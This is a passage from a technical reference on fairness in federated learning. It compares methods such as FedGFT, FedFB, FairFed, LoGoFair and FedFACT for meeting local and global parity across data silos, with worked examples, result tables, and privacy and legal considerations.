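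At the college, C is negative, so both departments adjust the model to accept more women and fewer men, even though neither has a local gap. One more accepted woman raises the women's overall rate by 1 point, whichever department she applied to. Under a penalty on local gaps, she would change the local gap by about 1 point in Department A, which has 90 women, and by 10 points in Department B, which has 10. FedGFT also lets a silo with only women or only men help correct the global gap, which a local penalty cannot do.

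The method works because b and d are headcounts, which stay the same while the model changes. Only a_k and c_k change during training, and each silo can calculate its own. If every silo takes a single step using all its records, the average of those steps equals the step pooled training would take on the penalised loss. Extra local steps cause the same drift as in ordinary federated averaging.

For equal opportunity, the silos count only qualified people, and the headcounts are again fixed. For precision, the denominator is the number of women the model approves, which changes with every training step. The server can still measure the global precision gap from counts, but the simple sum no longer gives the right direction for training. Wang and colleagues leave such measures to future work. One possible extension, suggested by calculus, is for the server to send out each group's current overall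 precision and for the silos to treat it as fixed for one round.

Training also needs quantities that change smoothly, which yes-or-no decisions don't. FedGFT therefore replaces approvals with predicted probabilities, but two groups with the same average probability can still have different approval rates. Suppose every man has a predicted probability of 0.6, while half the women have 0.9 and the other half have 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, but a cut-off of 0.5 would approve all the men and only half the women.

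Wang and colleagues tested FedGFT with ten silos over 20 runs. The table gives statistical parity gaps in percentage points for the most uneven division, with accuracy in brackets. The Adult results compare white people with everyone else. The CelebA model predicts whether someone in a photograph is smiling, and its results compare men with women.

| | Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain federated averaging | 2.9 (79.8%) | 14.7 (91.4%) |
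| Local reweighting | 2.0 (79.2%) | 13.7 (91.9%) |
| FedGFT | 0.8 (80.0%) | 8.1 (88.9%) |

FedGFT did not reduce accuracy on Adult, where the gap was already small. On CelebA, it removed less than half the gap and reduced accuracy by 2.5 points. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in how often the men and women in the photographs smile, and removing that part would necessarily reduce accuracy.

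For equal opportunity, FedGFT cut the gap on Adult from 5.2 points to 0.9, but local reweighting did slightly better on CelebA in every setting. These equal opportunity results are weak evidence about cases like the college, because a random split within each combination of group and outcome makes the local and global gaps nearly equal.

Closing a global gap can also create local ones. If the college kept the men's acceptance rates at 20% and 80% and accepted all the women in Department B, it would have to accept 71% of the women in Department A to reach parity. Department A would then have a 51-point gap in women's favour. Other methods limit the gap within each silo as well as the global gap.

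### Adding up counts without revealing them

Group counts can be sensitive. A small clinic that reports one woman with a positive prediction may reveal something about a particular patient, and a bank may not want competitors to know how many women it turns down.

Secure summation lets the server compute a total without seeing each silo's count. Suppose two banks approved 135 and 320 women. They agree on a secret random number, say 1,000, which the first adds to its count and the second subtracts. The server receives 1,135 and −680, which still add up to 455. In a larger federation, every pair of silos agrees on such a number. With only two banks, either could subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's, so the protection requires at least three silos. Changes in the total can also reveal a silo's count. If the total rises by 20 when a clinic joins and nothing else has changed,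 the clinic's count is 20.

Differential privacy limits what the totals themselves reveal about individuals. The silos add random noise so that changing one person's record would barely alter the probability of any published result. A parameter ε sets how much the probability may change, and a smaller ε requires more noise. With one common kind of noise and ε = 0.5, a count is typically off by about three people. This makes fairness harder to check for small groups, because an error of three people shifts an approval rate by 30 percentage points in a group of ten but by only 0.3 points in a group of 1,000.

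*Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) works out the loss in accuracy. In its method, silos send noisy statistics, which the server uses to estimate each person's chance of the good outcome. The silos then send noisy counts of how many men and women score in each range, and the server chooses a cut-off for each group to keep the statistical parity gap within a limit. Xue and Yu prove that the gap exceeds the limit by at most a small margin, which shrinks as the data grow.

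They divide the loss of accuracy into four parts: the difficulty of the prediction itself, the noise added to protect the prediction model, the cost of estimating fair cut-offs, and the noise added to protect that estimate. With S silos of N records each, the error in the cut-offs has two components, which grow in proportion to

1/√(SN) from sampling, and 1/(εN√S) from privacy noise

leaving aside logarithmic factors. Dividing the same records among five silos instead of keeping them in one leaves the first component unchanged and multiplies the second by √5, or about 2.2. In simulations with 7,200 records, the method made more errors as Xue and Yu increased the number of silos from one to five.

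The theory assumes that every silo's records come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover cases like the college. Xue and Yu leave silos with different distributions to future work. Their tests on real data, including the Adult dataset, used only one silo.

### FedFB: adjusting the weights of groups

FedGFT adds a penalty to the loss. FedFB, from Zeng and colleagues, instead changes how much each kind of error counts. It adapts FairBatch, which their silos used for locally fair training, so that the whole federation shares one set of weights.

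The adaptation relies on an identity:

group's approval rate = share who would repay − repayers rejected + non-repayers approved

with all three terms as fractions of the group. For the men in the first table of this reference, that is 60% − 6% + 8% = 62%, and for the women 40% − 10% + 12% = 42%. The server can therefore calculate the parity gap from errors, which the silos measure during training anyway. FedFB proceeds as follows:

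1. The server sends out the model and a pair of weights for each group, one for wrongly approving non-repayers and one for wrongly rejecting repayers.
2. Each silo trains on its own records with those weights.
3. Each silo calculates its part of each group's losses, divided by the size of the group in the whole federation.
4. The server adds up these parts by secure summation and averages the models.
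5. If men are ahead, the server raises the weight on wrongly approved men and lowers the weight on wrongly rejected men. It does the opposite for women.
6. The server sends out the new model and weights, and the cycle repeats.

With two groups, the weights change by the same amount each time, however large the gap is, so a large step could overshoot when the gap is nearly closed. Zeng and colleagues prove that the weights converge to the best values for two groups if the model finishes training under each set of weights before the server changes them, which rarely happens in practice.

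Zeng and colleagues tested FedFB on the same data, and with the same measure of disparity, as locally fair training. The table gives disparities in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets:

| | Synthetic | Adult | COMPAS | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedFB | 5.1 (72.5%) | 2.8 (80.4%) | 8.6 (60.6%) | 0.0 (88.3%) |
| Locally fair federated averaging | 30.5 (82.3%) | 12.3 (80.1%) | 5.9 (59.5%) | 1.7 (89.3%) |
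| Pooled fair training | 2.8 (72.6%) | 1.0 (81.4%) | 3.6 (61.6%) | 0.0 (88.3%) |

FedFB came close to pooled training on the synthetic data and Adult. Its accuracy on the synthetic data was 10 points below that of locally fair averaging, but pooled fair training lost just as much, so the loss comes from requiring parity on these data rather than from keeping the records apart. On COMPAS, FedFB left a larger gap than locally fair averaging, but its result varied by about 3 points between runs, and five runs are too few to tell which method is better. On Bank, FedFB did no better than predicting refusal for everyone.

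Dividing the data more unevenly between silos did not make FedFB less fair. On the synthetic data, its disparity was 5.8 points with the most even division and 1.3 points with the most uneven.

Ezzeldin and colleagues object that FedFB requires silos to report how the model performs on each group, which could leak information about their records. Secure summation removes much of this risk because the server then receives only totals. Zeng and colleagues also tried rounding each reported loss to 10 bits, which limits how much it can reveal, and FedFB still performed well.

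### FairFed: adjusting the weights of silos

Ezzeldin and colleagues' own method, FairFed, leaves the correction of bias to the silos and changes how much each silo's model counts in the average. In each round, the server obtains the global gap by securely adding up the silos' contributions, much as in FedGFT. Each silo then calculates the distance between its local gap and the global one:

Δ_k = |global gap − local gap at silo k|

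and its weight changes according to

new weight = old weight − β × (Δ_k − average Δ)

after which the server rescales the weights to add up to 1. The parameter β sets the speed of the change. Silos whose gaps are closer than average to the global gap gain influence, and the others lose it.

At the college, the global gap is −48 points and both local gaps are zero. Both departments are 48 points from the global gap, so the average distance is also 48, the bracket is zero for each department, and the weights never change. Local correction has no effect either, because there are no local gaps to correct. FairFed therefore reduces to plain federated averaging and leaves the global gap in place. The weights also stay fixed in any other case where all the local gaps are equal, because FairFed measures the global gap correctly but uses it only to weight the silos relative to one another.

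The ranking can also seem perverse. If two equally large banks have gaps of 0 and 20 points and the global gap is 20, then with β = 1 the fair bank's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in one round. Ezzeldin and colleagues reason that a silo whose gap resembles the global one is likely to correct the right problem when it adjusts its own model. This is plausible when silos differ mainly in how many men and women they have, but not when the gap arises between silos.

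When a silo has only one group, it has no local gap between groups to measure, so FairFed instead uses the difference between the silo's accuracy and the federation's average accuracy. This difference is not necessarily related to fairness.

In Ezzeldin and colleagues' most uneven division of the Adult dataset, FairFed with local reweighting left an equal opportunity gap of 1.7 points, close to FedFB's 1.9. Without FairFed, the best of three local methods left a gap of 5.2 points. FairFed's results depended heavily on the local method. With one that removes information about sex from the features, the gap was 2.3 points in the most uneven division but 18.7 in the even one, about the same as with no correction.

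The improvement was smaller when each silo was a US state, with a fall from 6.2 points to 5.0. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Adult, FairFed's accuracy in the most uneven division averaged 68% and varied by 19 points between runs. Predicting low income for everyone would have been about 76% accurate, so some runs must have failed badly.

### Function tracking: comparing whole distributions of scores

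As a substitute for approvals, FedGFT compares only men's and women's average scores. *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking* (Rychener, Kuhn and Hu, 2025) compares the whole distributions of scores, so two groups with the same average but different spreads would not count as equal.

Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the scores of pairs of people. It adds the average similarity between two men's scores to the average between two women's, then subtracts twice the average between a man's and a woman's. The result is zero when the score distributions for men and women match. Many pairs involve people at different silos, so no silo can calculate its contribution alone.

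Function tracking solves this with small samples. At the start of each round, the server collects the model's scores for perhaps 100 men and 100 women from across the federation and sends both lists to the silos. Each silo adjusts the model to move its women's scores towards values that are more common in the men's list than in the women's, and its men's scores the other way. It scales the two adjustments by the federation's proportions of men and women, as FedGFT does. The lists go out of date as the model changes, so the server replaces them every round.

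In this scheme, the silos share scores rather than features or outcomes, and they can add noise to the scores to provide differential privacy. Rychener and colleagues prove that, on average, adding this noise has the same effect as using a blurrier measure of how similar the groups' score distributions are. Training still aims to make the distributions equal, but it is less sensitive to small differences between scores.

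One of their experiments shows that a purely global requirement can allow large gaps at every silo. They created ten silos, each half men and half women. At five silos nearly all the men and almost none of the women qualify, and at the other five the opposite holds. The most accurate model has no global gap but a gap of almost 100 points at every silo. Function tracking and pooled training both kept this model's high accuracy, while a penalty on local gaps made the model much less accurate.

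The methods' results were closer on real data. With American communities divided by state, function tracking and FairFed both came close to pooled training. On COMPAS, divided into three age groups, a local penalty did as well as function tracking for target gaps of 10 points or more, but lost much more accuracy at smaller gaps. Function tracking stayed close to pooled training down to about 5 points. Stronger penalties made its model less accurate and less fair, which Rychener and colleagues attribute to noise from the small samples.

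### Correction by the server alone

All these methods need silos to change their training or report something new. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Server Steps In*, propose a correction that needs neither. Their method, EquFL, has three stages:

1. During the first half of training, the server saves the shared model from each round.
2. It then creates about 1,000 artificial records, adjusting them until training on them moves the model from one saved version to a later one, much as the silos' real records did.
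3. In the remaining rounds, it calculates which change in the parameters would reduce the gap on the artificial records, and adds that change to the average of the silos' updates.

With the American states and Puerto Rico as 51 silos, EquFL cut the statistical parity gap by sex in income predictions from 9.3 points to 2.7. FedFB cut it to 5.9 points and FairFed to 8.4. This comparison favours EquFL, because Yu and colleagues trained it separately for each fairness measure but evaluated the other methods' models on every measure. When they trained EquFL for equalized odds, its parity gap by sex was 6.3 points, slightly more than FedFB's. EquFL cut the parity gap by race only from 20.8 points to 18.6.

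EquFL's main weakness is that its artificial records may not represent real people well. Yu and colleagues prove that the method reduces unfairness if the artificial records correct the model in nearly the same direction as the silos' own data would, but the server cannot check this without group counts. The artificial records also include sex or race only if the model uses it as an input. A federation that adopted EquFL would still need counts from the silos to find out whether it had reduced unfairness.

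### Silos that do not know who belongs to which group

Some organisations have no record of the sensitive attribute, and some are not allowed to collect it. In the United States, fair-lending rules generally stop lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages.

Leaving such silos out of the sum can hide the problem. If Department B did not record sex, the college would have figures only for Department A and find no gap.

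A silo could instead estimate the attribute from other features, which Xue and Yu mention as a possible extension of their method, but errors in the estimates would distort the measured gap. If the college guessed sex wrongly for 10% of its applicants, with errors unrelated to department or acceptance, the group labelled as women would contain 90% women and 10% men. Its acceptance rate would be 0.9 × 26% + 0.1 × 74% = 30.8%, and the rate for the group labelled as men would be 69.2%. The measured gap would be 38 points instead of 48. If the college knew the error rate, it could correct the measured gap by dividing it by 0.8. Real errors are harder to correct because they can be related to the decision. A guess based on occupation, for example, is wrong more often for people in jobs that are unusual for their sex, and occupation may also affect the decision.

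Deliberate noise avoids that difficulty. People or silos can flip the recorded attribute at random with a known probability. This protects individuals and allows the same correction, but makes the estimate less precise.

### False reports and harmful updates

Every method that relies on reported counts fails if the counts are false. A silo might misreport to avoid a burdensome correction or to hide its record.

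*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem. Each silo counts the approved and refused people in each group, adds noise to the counts and encrypts them. The server can sum the encrypted counts without reading them, and decrypting the totals requires enough silos to act together. Each silo supplies a cryptographic proof that every count lies between zero and the silo's number of records.

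Such a proof rules out impossible counts but not false ones within the permitted range, so "verifiable" here means that the total is correct if the reports are correct. For example, Department A could report 66 accepted and 24 refused women instead of 18 and 72, and the college's overall rate for women would appear to be 74%, the same as for men.

Ali and colleagues tested the system on intensive-care records divided among 30 simulated hospitals. It reduced the statistical parity gap by race in predicted deaths from 23.1 points to 3.1. The gap was 14.2 points with locally fair training and 1.8 with pooled fair training. Each round of verification took about three minutes with 100 silos. Parity is a doubtful goal for this task, though, because the model should predict more deaths in a group whose patients are more seriously ill.

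A silo can also do harm through its model update, by making the shared model less fair while keeping it accurate. Checks that look only at accuracy will miss this. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, limit the damage by giving each silo a weight proportional to

η − (size of its local equal opportunity gap)

where η is slightly more than 1. With η = 1.01 and local gaps of 85, 22 and 22 points, the three silos get 9%, 45% and 45% of the weight. A more biased silo always has less influence, and no silo drops out completely. FairFed offers neither guarantee, since a silo keeps its influence as long as its gap stays near the global one, and repeated reductions can bring a silo's weight down to zero.

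In a test on Taiwanese credit data, Fairis cut a harmful silo's weight by 41% to 54% compared with a rule that ignores both fairness and size. It gave no protection when the honest silos were already unfair, because the harmful silo then did not stand out from them. With no attacker, no rule was consistently the fairest.

Like other methods based on local gaps, Fairis can miss unfairness that appears only when groups are combined. If each department at a college treated qualified men and women alike, Fairis would give the departments equal weights however large the college's overall gap was. It also penalises an honest hospital whose patients are hard to treat equally well. Finally, it relies on silos to report their local gaps truthfully. Trivedi and colleagues say that ruling out forged figures would require a proof that the silo calculated its gap correctly, which they do not provide.

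### Which silo pays for parity

Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024) found in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms* that training for statistical parity tends to pull every group's predictions towards those of the largest group. In a federation, this can reduce accuracy at the silo where the overall minority is concentrated, even if every silo reports honestly and the algorithm is perfect.

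For example, suppose a federation has 800 men and 200 women, and its most accurate model approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Suppose also that each changed decision reduces accuracy by about the same amount. Raising the women's rate to 60% changes 40 decisions, while lowering the men's to 40% changes 160, so training raises the women's rate. If one silo has 160 of the women and 40 of the men, 32 of its 200 decisions change, or 16%. At the other silos combined, 8 of 800 decisions change, or 1%.

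Lei, Gohari and Farnia propose training for the least favourable mix of groups within a set distance of the real mix, instead of for the real mix alone. The smaller group then counts for more, and the result depends less on which group is in the majority. In the example, a shared approval rate of 50% would change 10% of the decisions at every silo, but it would change 100 decisions in total instead of 40.

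## Meeting local and global requirements together

Since neither local nor global fairness guarantees the other, a federation may want both. How much it must give up to get both depends mainly on how the qualified people are distributed across the silos. For the college, this loss can be calculated exactly.

### What each requirement costs at the college

Suppose that 20% of the applicants to Department A and 80% of those to Department B are qualified, that these rates are the same for each sex, and that the model identifies every qualified applicant correctly. With no fairness requirement, it accepts exactly the qualified applicants and is right about all 200 people. It accepts 20% of each sex in A and 80% of each sex in B, so it already has local parity, and requiring local parity doesn't reduce its accuracy.

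Global parity lowers the model's accuracy by 24 points. Of the 100 women, 26 are qualified, and of the 100 men, 74 are. To close this 48-point gap, the model has to accept unqualified women or refuse qualified men. Each of these mistakes closes the gap by 1 point because there are 100 people of each sex, so the model must make 48 mistakes in 200 decisions. It could, for example, accept 24 unqualified women in A and refuse 24 qualified men in B. Women's acceptance rate would then be 27 points higher than men's in each department.

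Local parity rules that solution out. If A accepts both sexes at rate r_A and B accepts both at rate r_B, the global gap is 0.8 × (r_B − r_A), which is zero only when the two rates are equal. If both departments accept 50%, A accepts 30 unqualified people and B refuses 30 qualified ones. These 60 mistakes lower accuracy by 30 points. Any other common rate between 20% and 80% leads to the same number of mistakes, because lowering the rate by 1 point removes one mistake in A and adds one in B.

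| Requirement | Accepted in A (women, men) | Accepted in B (women, men) | Mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or local parity | 20%, 20% | 80%, 80% | 0 | 100% |
| Global parity | 47%, 20% | 80%, 53% | 48 | 76% |
| Both | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 60 | 70% |

Small tolerances reduce the college's loss, and a global tolerance reduces it more than a local one. If the college keeps exact local parity but allows a global gap of 10 points, the departments' rates can differ by 12.5 points and the loss falls from 30 points to about 24. If it keeps exact global parity but allows local gaps of 10 points, the loss falls only to about 28.

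The choice of fairness measure matters more than the tolerance. Requiring equal opportunity does not reduce accuracy here, because the model that accepts every qualified applicant treats qualified men and women alike in each department and overall. If the model were better at recognising qualified people in one department than in the other, the uneven weights would create a global gap again.

With more than two silos, meeting both requirements no longer forces every silo to the same rate. The local condition leaves one approval rate per silo, and global parity adds a single equation:

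Σ_k r_k × [p_k(1) − p_k(0)] = 0

Suppose three banks receive 60%, 20% and 20% of the male applicants, and 20%, 40% and 40% of the female applicants. If the banks approve 50%, 30% and 70% of their applicants, with the same rate for men and women at each bank, both sexes have an overall approval rate of 50%. The second and third banks each receive a share of the women that is 20 percentage points larger than their share of the men, so the overall gap depends only on the average of their two rates and how it compares with the first bank's rate. Here both are 50%, so there is no gap.

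### The best accuracy any model could reach

Hamman and Dutta turn this kind of calculation into a general program. Its input is a table of how many people of each sex, at each silo, have each true outcome, which the server can put together from the silos' counts. The unknowns are the approval rates for each of those combinations, eight in all for two silos. The program looks for the rates that

minimise P(Ŷ ≠ Y), subject to I(A;Ŷ) ≤ ε_g and I(A;Ŷ|S) ≤ ε_l

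where ε_g and ε_l are the largest permitted global and local disparity in bits. Hamman and Dutta prove that the problem is convex. A mixture of two permitted solutions is therefore also permitted, and a standard solver can find the best solution without getting stuck at one that is only better than its neighbours.

For the college, with both limits at zero, the highest possible accuracy is the 70% in the table. In one of Hamman and Dutta's synthetic cases, where each of two silos draws 90% of its people from a different group, no model that meets both limits exactly can be more than 64% accurate. A federation that reached 62% on such data could gain at most two percentage points from a better algorithm. To improve further, it would have to relax a limit or choose another measure.

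Their plots also show that the loss of accuracy came almost entirely from the global limit in that uneven case, where redundant disparity dominated. Where masked disparity dominated, the loss came mainly from the local limit.

These ceilings are optimistic because they assume that approval rates can depend on the true outcome, such as whether an applicant will repay. Real models have to predict that outcome from imperfect features. For the Adult census data, Hamman and Dutta therefore allowed only rates achievable by adjusting the decisions of one trained classifier. The resulting ceiling is more realistic, but it applies only to adjustments of that classifier, and a different model might exceed it.

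### Adjusting decisions after training

Duan and colleagues use a similar program to produce actual decisions. Their method leaves training alone and corrects the result:

1. The silos train a model by ordinary federated averaging.
2. Each silo counts, for each group and true outcome, how many people it has and how many of them the model classifies correctly. It sends these counts to the server.
3. The server calculates how often each silo should classify each group correctly so as to keep accuracy as high as possible within the limits.
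4. Each silo reaches its targets by a lottery. For each person, it either follows the model or gives a fixed answer, with probabilities that depend on the person's group.

For equal opportunity, let z_k(a) be the approval rate among qualified members of group a at silo k, and q_k(a) the fraction of the group's qualified members who are there. The limits are

|z_k(1) − z_k(0)| ≤ ε_k at every silo, and |Σ_k q_k(1) z_k(1) − Σ_k q_k(0) z_k(0)| ≤ ε_0 overall

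Both expressions and accuracy are weighted sums of the unknown rates, so the server can solve for the rates with a linear program, which is quick even for 50 silos. If a tolerance changes, the server solves the program again without retraining.

For example, a model might approve 90% of the men who would repay and refuse 80% of those who would not. If a lottery picks 10% of men to be refused whatever the model predicts, and the bank follows the model for the rest, the bank approves 81% of the repayers and refuses 82% of the non-repayers.

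Duan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. They split Adult into people with and without a doctorate, and measured statistical parity by sex. ACSPublicCoverage, which concerns public health insurance, has 50 states as silos, and the measure was equal opportunity by race. HM10000 contains 10,000 images of skin lesions in four diagnostic classes, which they divided among five silos by age, with equalized odds by sex as the measure. Each active limit was 1 percentage point. The table gives accuracy, followed by the average local gap and the global gap in points:

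| | Adult | ACSPublicCoverage | HM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84.5% (28.7, 22.6) | 77.8% (10.3, 6.2) | 75.4% (42.1, 19.8) |
| Local limits only | 81.0% (4.4, 2.3) | 76.5% (4.8, 2.0) | 69.5% (11.6, 16.1) |
| Global limit only | 81.0% (15.5, 0.3) | 76.6% (16.3, 0.1) | 74.9% (24.1, 4.8) |
| Both | 81.0% (3.9, 0.3) | 76.4% (4.1, 0.1) | 69.4% (11.3, 5.6) |

Enforcing local fairness alone cut the global gap by 89.8% on Adult and 67.7% on ACSPublicCoverage, but by only about 19% on HM10000 (the paper gives 20%). The Adult result is less surprising because few people in the data have a doctorate, so one silo holds nearly everybody and its local gap is almost the same as the global gap.

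A global limit was less reliable at reducing local gaps. It cut them by almost half on Adult and HM10000 but raised the average local gap by 58% on ACSPublicCoverage. This is probably because the server makes its corrections where they reduce accuracy least. With 50 states to choose from, it can meet the global limit by creating large gaps in some of them.

In all three cases, meeting both requirements together lowered accuracy by not much more than the more demanding one did alone. The added loss was larger at the college, where the second requirement lowered accuracy by 6 points more than the first alone. On HM10000 the order was also reversed, with global fairness lowering accuracy by half a point and local fairness by about 6.

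On HM10000, the average gap on new images was 11 points, even though the local limit was 1. The server had set its targets using a fifth of the images, about 2,000. Split across five silos, two sexes and four diagnoses, these form 40 groups with an average of 50 images each, and far fewer for rare diagnoses. Rates measured on so few images don't reliably predict the rates for new patients.

Noise added for privacy also makes the counts less exact, but the method still worked fairly well on the Adult dataset. Under strict differential privacy (ε = 0.05), the local and global gaps were 7.6 and 7.2 points, still well below those of the uncorrected model.

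### LoGoFair: moving cut-offs

If a bank has to approve fewer men, choosing whom to refuse by lottery wastes information, because it refuses strong applicants as often as weak ones. Raising the cut-off for men would refuse only the approved men with the lowest scores. *LoGoFair* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out the cut-offs that lose the least accuracy while meeting both local and global fairness limits.

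Their method also starts from a trained model and needs a score η for each person, the probability of a good outcome given the person's features, group and silo. Without fairness limits, the most accurate rule approves everyone with a score above ½. For statistical parity, their formula reduces to a separate cut-off for each group at each silo:

cut-off = ½ ± ½ × [ λ / P(A=a) + μ_k / P(A=a, S=k) ]

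with a plus sign for men and a minus sign for women. The number λ is common to the whole federation and corrects the global gap. Each silo has its own μ_k, which corrects its local gap.

Suppose two silos are the same size, and each is half men and half women. If λ is 0.1 and μ_k is zero, the cut-offs are 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. If one silo finds that these cut-offs overcorrect among its own applicants, it might set its μ_k to −0.025, which brings its cut-offs to 0.55 for men and 0.45 for women.

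To find these numbers, each silo repeatedly adjusts its own μ_k and sends the server a suggested direction for changing λ, and the server combines the suggestions. The calculation is again convex, and in the experiments it settled within ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting rule is the most accurate within the limits, assuming that the scores are exactly right and that no single score is shared by a noticeable fraction of people. A trained model estimates the scores, so a real federation gets an approximation of this rule.

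The tests of LoGoFair used five silos and limits of 1 percentage point on the global and local parity gaps. On the Adult dataset, with men and women divided unevenly among the silos, LoGoFair reduced the global gap from 17.6 points to 2.0 and the gap at the worst silo from 19.2 to 4.9, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.1%. With only the global limit, the worst silo still had a gap of 8.9 points. With only the local limits, the global gap was 4.7 points.

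They divided the data using Ezzeldin and colleagues' method, which keeps local and global gaps nearly equal. Meeting one requirement therefore mostly helps to meet the other, unlike at the college.

### FedFACT: more groups, more outcomes and two versions

LoGoFair handles two groups and yes-or-no decisions. FedFACT, which several of the same researchers worked on, allows any number of groups and outcomes. One version of FedFACT corrects a finished model, and the other works during training.

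The version for finished models extends LoGoFair's method of comparing one score with a cut-off. It reweights the probabilities of all the possible outcomes, using weights that depend on the person's group and silo, and picks the outcome with the highest result. Its guarantee is similar to LoGoFair's.

In the training version, the server keeps a penalty for the global fairness gap, and each silo keeps one for its local gap. Each penalty rises while the corresponding gap is above its limit. The penalties determine how much each kind of mistake counts for each group, as FedFB's weights do, but the result can differ from silo to silo. Each silo trains both the shared model and its own model with mistakes weighted this way, and combines their predictions, giving more weight to the model with the lower loss.

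Zhang and colleagues prove that the outcome approaches the best possible balance, with an error proportional to 1/√T after T rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes that each round's training produces a model close to the best one for the current penalties. It applies to a mixture of the models from all the rounds, but the models from the last few rounds worked well in practice.

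To make the test harder than LoGoFair's, they divided the data so that the relation between group and outcome differed across silos. The table shows results for statistical parity, listing accuracy, then the global gap and the worst local gap in points. The ENEM dataset contains results from a Brazilian school-leaving exam.

| | COMPAS | Adult | CelebA | ENEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain federated averaging | 69.1% (25.1, 40.4) | 85.3% (16.0, 23.6) | 89.9% (13.6, 17.4) | 72.4% (18.2, 30.7) |
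| Duan and colleagues | 63.0% (7.7, 10.4) | 81.0% (2.9, 5.7) | 86.3% (5.0, 7.6) | 66.9% (2.0, 7.2) |
| FedFACT during training | 61.4% (6.8, 7.9) | 81.2% (0.6, 2.4) | 86.4% (3.6, 6.3) | 65.6% (0.4, 1.8) |
| FedFACT after training | 64.4% (4.1, 6.8) | 81.3% (0.5, 2.9) | 87.8% (0.9, 2.5) | 70.9% (0.7, 2.1) |

When applied after training, FedFACT was more accurate and fairer than Duan and colleagues' lottery on all four datasets, as one would expect if refusing marginal applicants reduces accuracy less than refusing random ones. The difference in accuracy was 4 points on ENEM but negligible on Adult.

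Even here, the two requirements hardly conflicted. On Adult, the version with only local limits left a global gap of 0.5 points, the same as the version with both. FedFACT can evidently meet both limits approximately when they are compatible. These figures can't show how it would perform where global parity forces a large loss of accuracy.

### Giving each silo its own model

FedFACT's training version gives each silo a partly separate model. Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025) argue in *pFedFair* that local parity makes this necessary even when people with the same features and group have the same outcome at every silo. They prove that the most accurate rule that satisfies local parity can depend on which group is in the majority at the silo.

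For example, suppose that at each of two banks 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay, and a model predicts perfectly who they are. Bank 1 has 80 men and 20 women, and Bank 2 has 20 men and 80 women. Bank 1 reaches parity with the fewest mistakes by approving 60% of its women, which takes four wrong approvals. Bank 2 does so by approving only 40% of its men, which takes four wrong refusals. Together they make 8 mistakes, but they would make at least 20 if both banks had to approve men and women at a single shared rate.

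But the 8-mistake solution, which meets local parity with the fewest mistakes, is unfair overall. Bank 1 approves 60% of its applicants and has most of the men, while Bank 2 approves 40% and has most of the women, so across both banks 56% of men and 44% of women get loans. The two requirements therefore conflict even though men are as creditworthy at one bank as at the other, and the same is true of women.

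pFedFair aims only at local parity. The silos train a shared model for accuracy, without a fairness requirement, while each also trains its own model with three terms in the loss:

prediction loss + η × (dependence of predictions on group) + (γ/2) × (distance from the shared model)²

The last term lets a small silo's model benefit from training on the other silos' data, and a larger γ keeps that model closer to the shared one. Lei and colleagues report that this approach balances accuracy and local fairness better than a single shared model on census, reoffending and face-image data.

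*A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework* (Zhou and Goel, 2025) describes a simpler scheme that separates the two stages completely. The silos train a shared model with no fairness requirement, and each silo can then correct its own copy. They need not agree on a fairness measure, a tolerance or even a sensitive attribute, and they send no information about groups to the server. One silo could correct for sex, another for race, and a third could do nothing.

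Zhou and Goel try two corrections. One retrains only the last layer of the neural network, with a penalty for unfairness. The other leaves the model unchanged and changes some of its decisions at random, using a method from Hardt, Price and Srebro. Zhou and Goel report fairer results with little loss of accuracy on census, reoffending, heart-signal and chest X-ray data, especially when the silos differ most.

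For example, the model used by the bank in the first table of this reference approves 90% of male repayers, 75% of female repayers and 20% of non-repayers of each sex. To meet equalized odds with the fewest mistakes, the bank would refuse at random about 17% of the men whom the model approves, and approve at random about 4% of the men whom it refuses. This would lower the approval rate for male repayers to 75% and change nothing for women.

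Separate corrections also leave the global gap to chance, and at the college they would change nothing.

A federation can also sort the silos into clusters and train one model for each cluster, instead of one for everybody or one for each silo. A small bank then learns from similar banks without having to share a model with banks whose customers are very different. If all the silos in a cluster have the same group shares, a model with no local gaps has no gap across the cluster either, so any global gap must lie between clusters. The server could sort silos this way from headcounts alone. But if the clusters differ in group shares and each trains for its own accuracy, their approval rates may differ, as the two banks' did, and the global gap would return. To prevent this, the server would still need a global limit across all the clusters.

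### Decisions that depend on a person's sex or silo

Many of these methods require a person's group to be known when the decision is made. LoGoFair may approve a woman and refuse a man who has the same score at the same bank. Duan and colleagues' lottery gives them different odds of approval. Both methods explicitly treat people differently by sex, even if the purpose is to remove a disparity.

Using different cut-offs for different groups may also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by sex or race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex in any part of a credit transaction, so separate cut-offs for loans would be hard to defend. A lender also might not know the applicant's sex, which it would need to apply separate cut-offs.

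| Method | Uses group when deciding | Decision rule differs by silo |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| LoGoFair | Yes | Yes |
| FedFACT after training | Yes | Yes |
| FedFACT during training | No | Yes |
| pFedFair | No | Yes |
| Zhou and Goel, random changes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhou and Goel, last layer | No | Yes |

The methods with "No" in the middle column use a person's group only during training, to measure and penalise the gap. The silo still needs to record the group of each person in the training data, but applicants don't need to state theirs.

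Leaving the group out can reduce accuracy. FedFACT's training version was less accurate than its other version by 5 points on ENEM, 3 on COMPAS and 1 on CelebA, with almost no difference on Adult. Some of this gap may come from other differences in how the two versions train.

A model that never receives a person's sex can still use it indirectly. To raise women's approval rate, it can favour features that are more common among women, such as certain occupations. This would benefit men in those occupations and disadvantage women in mostly male ones, even though the correction was meant to help women.

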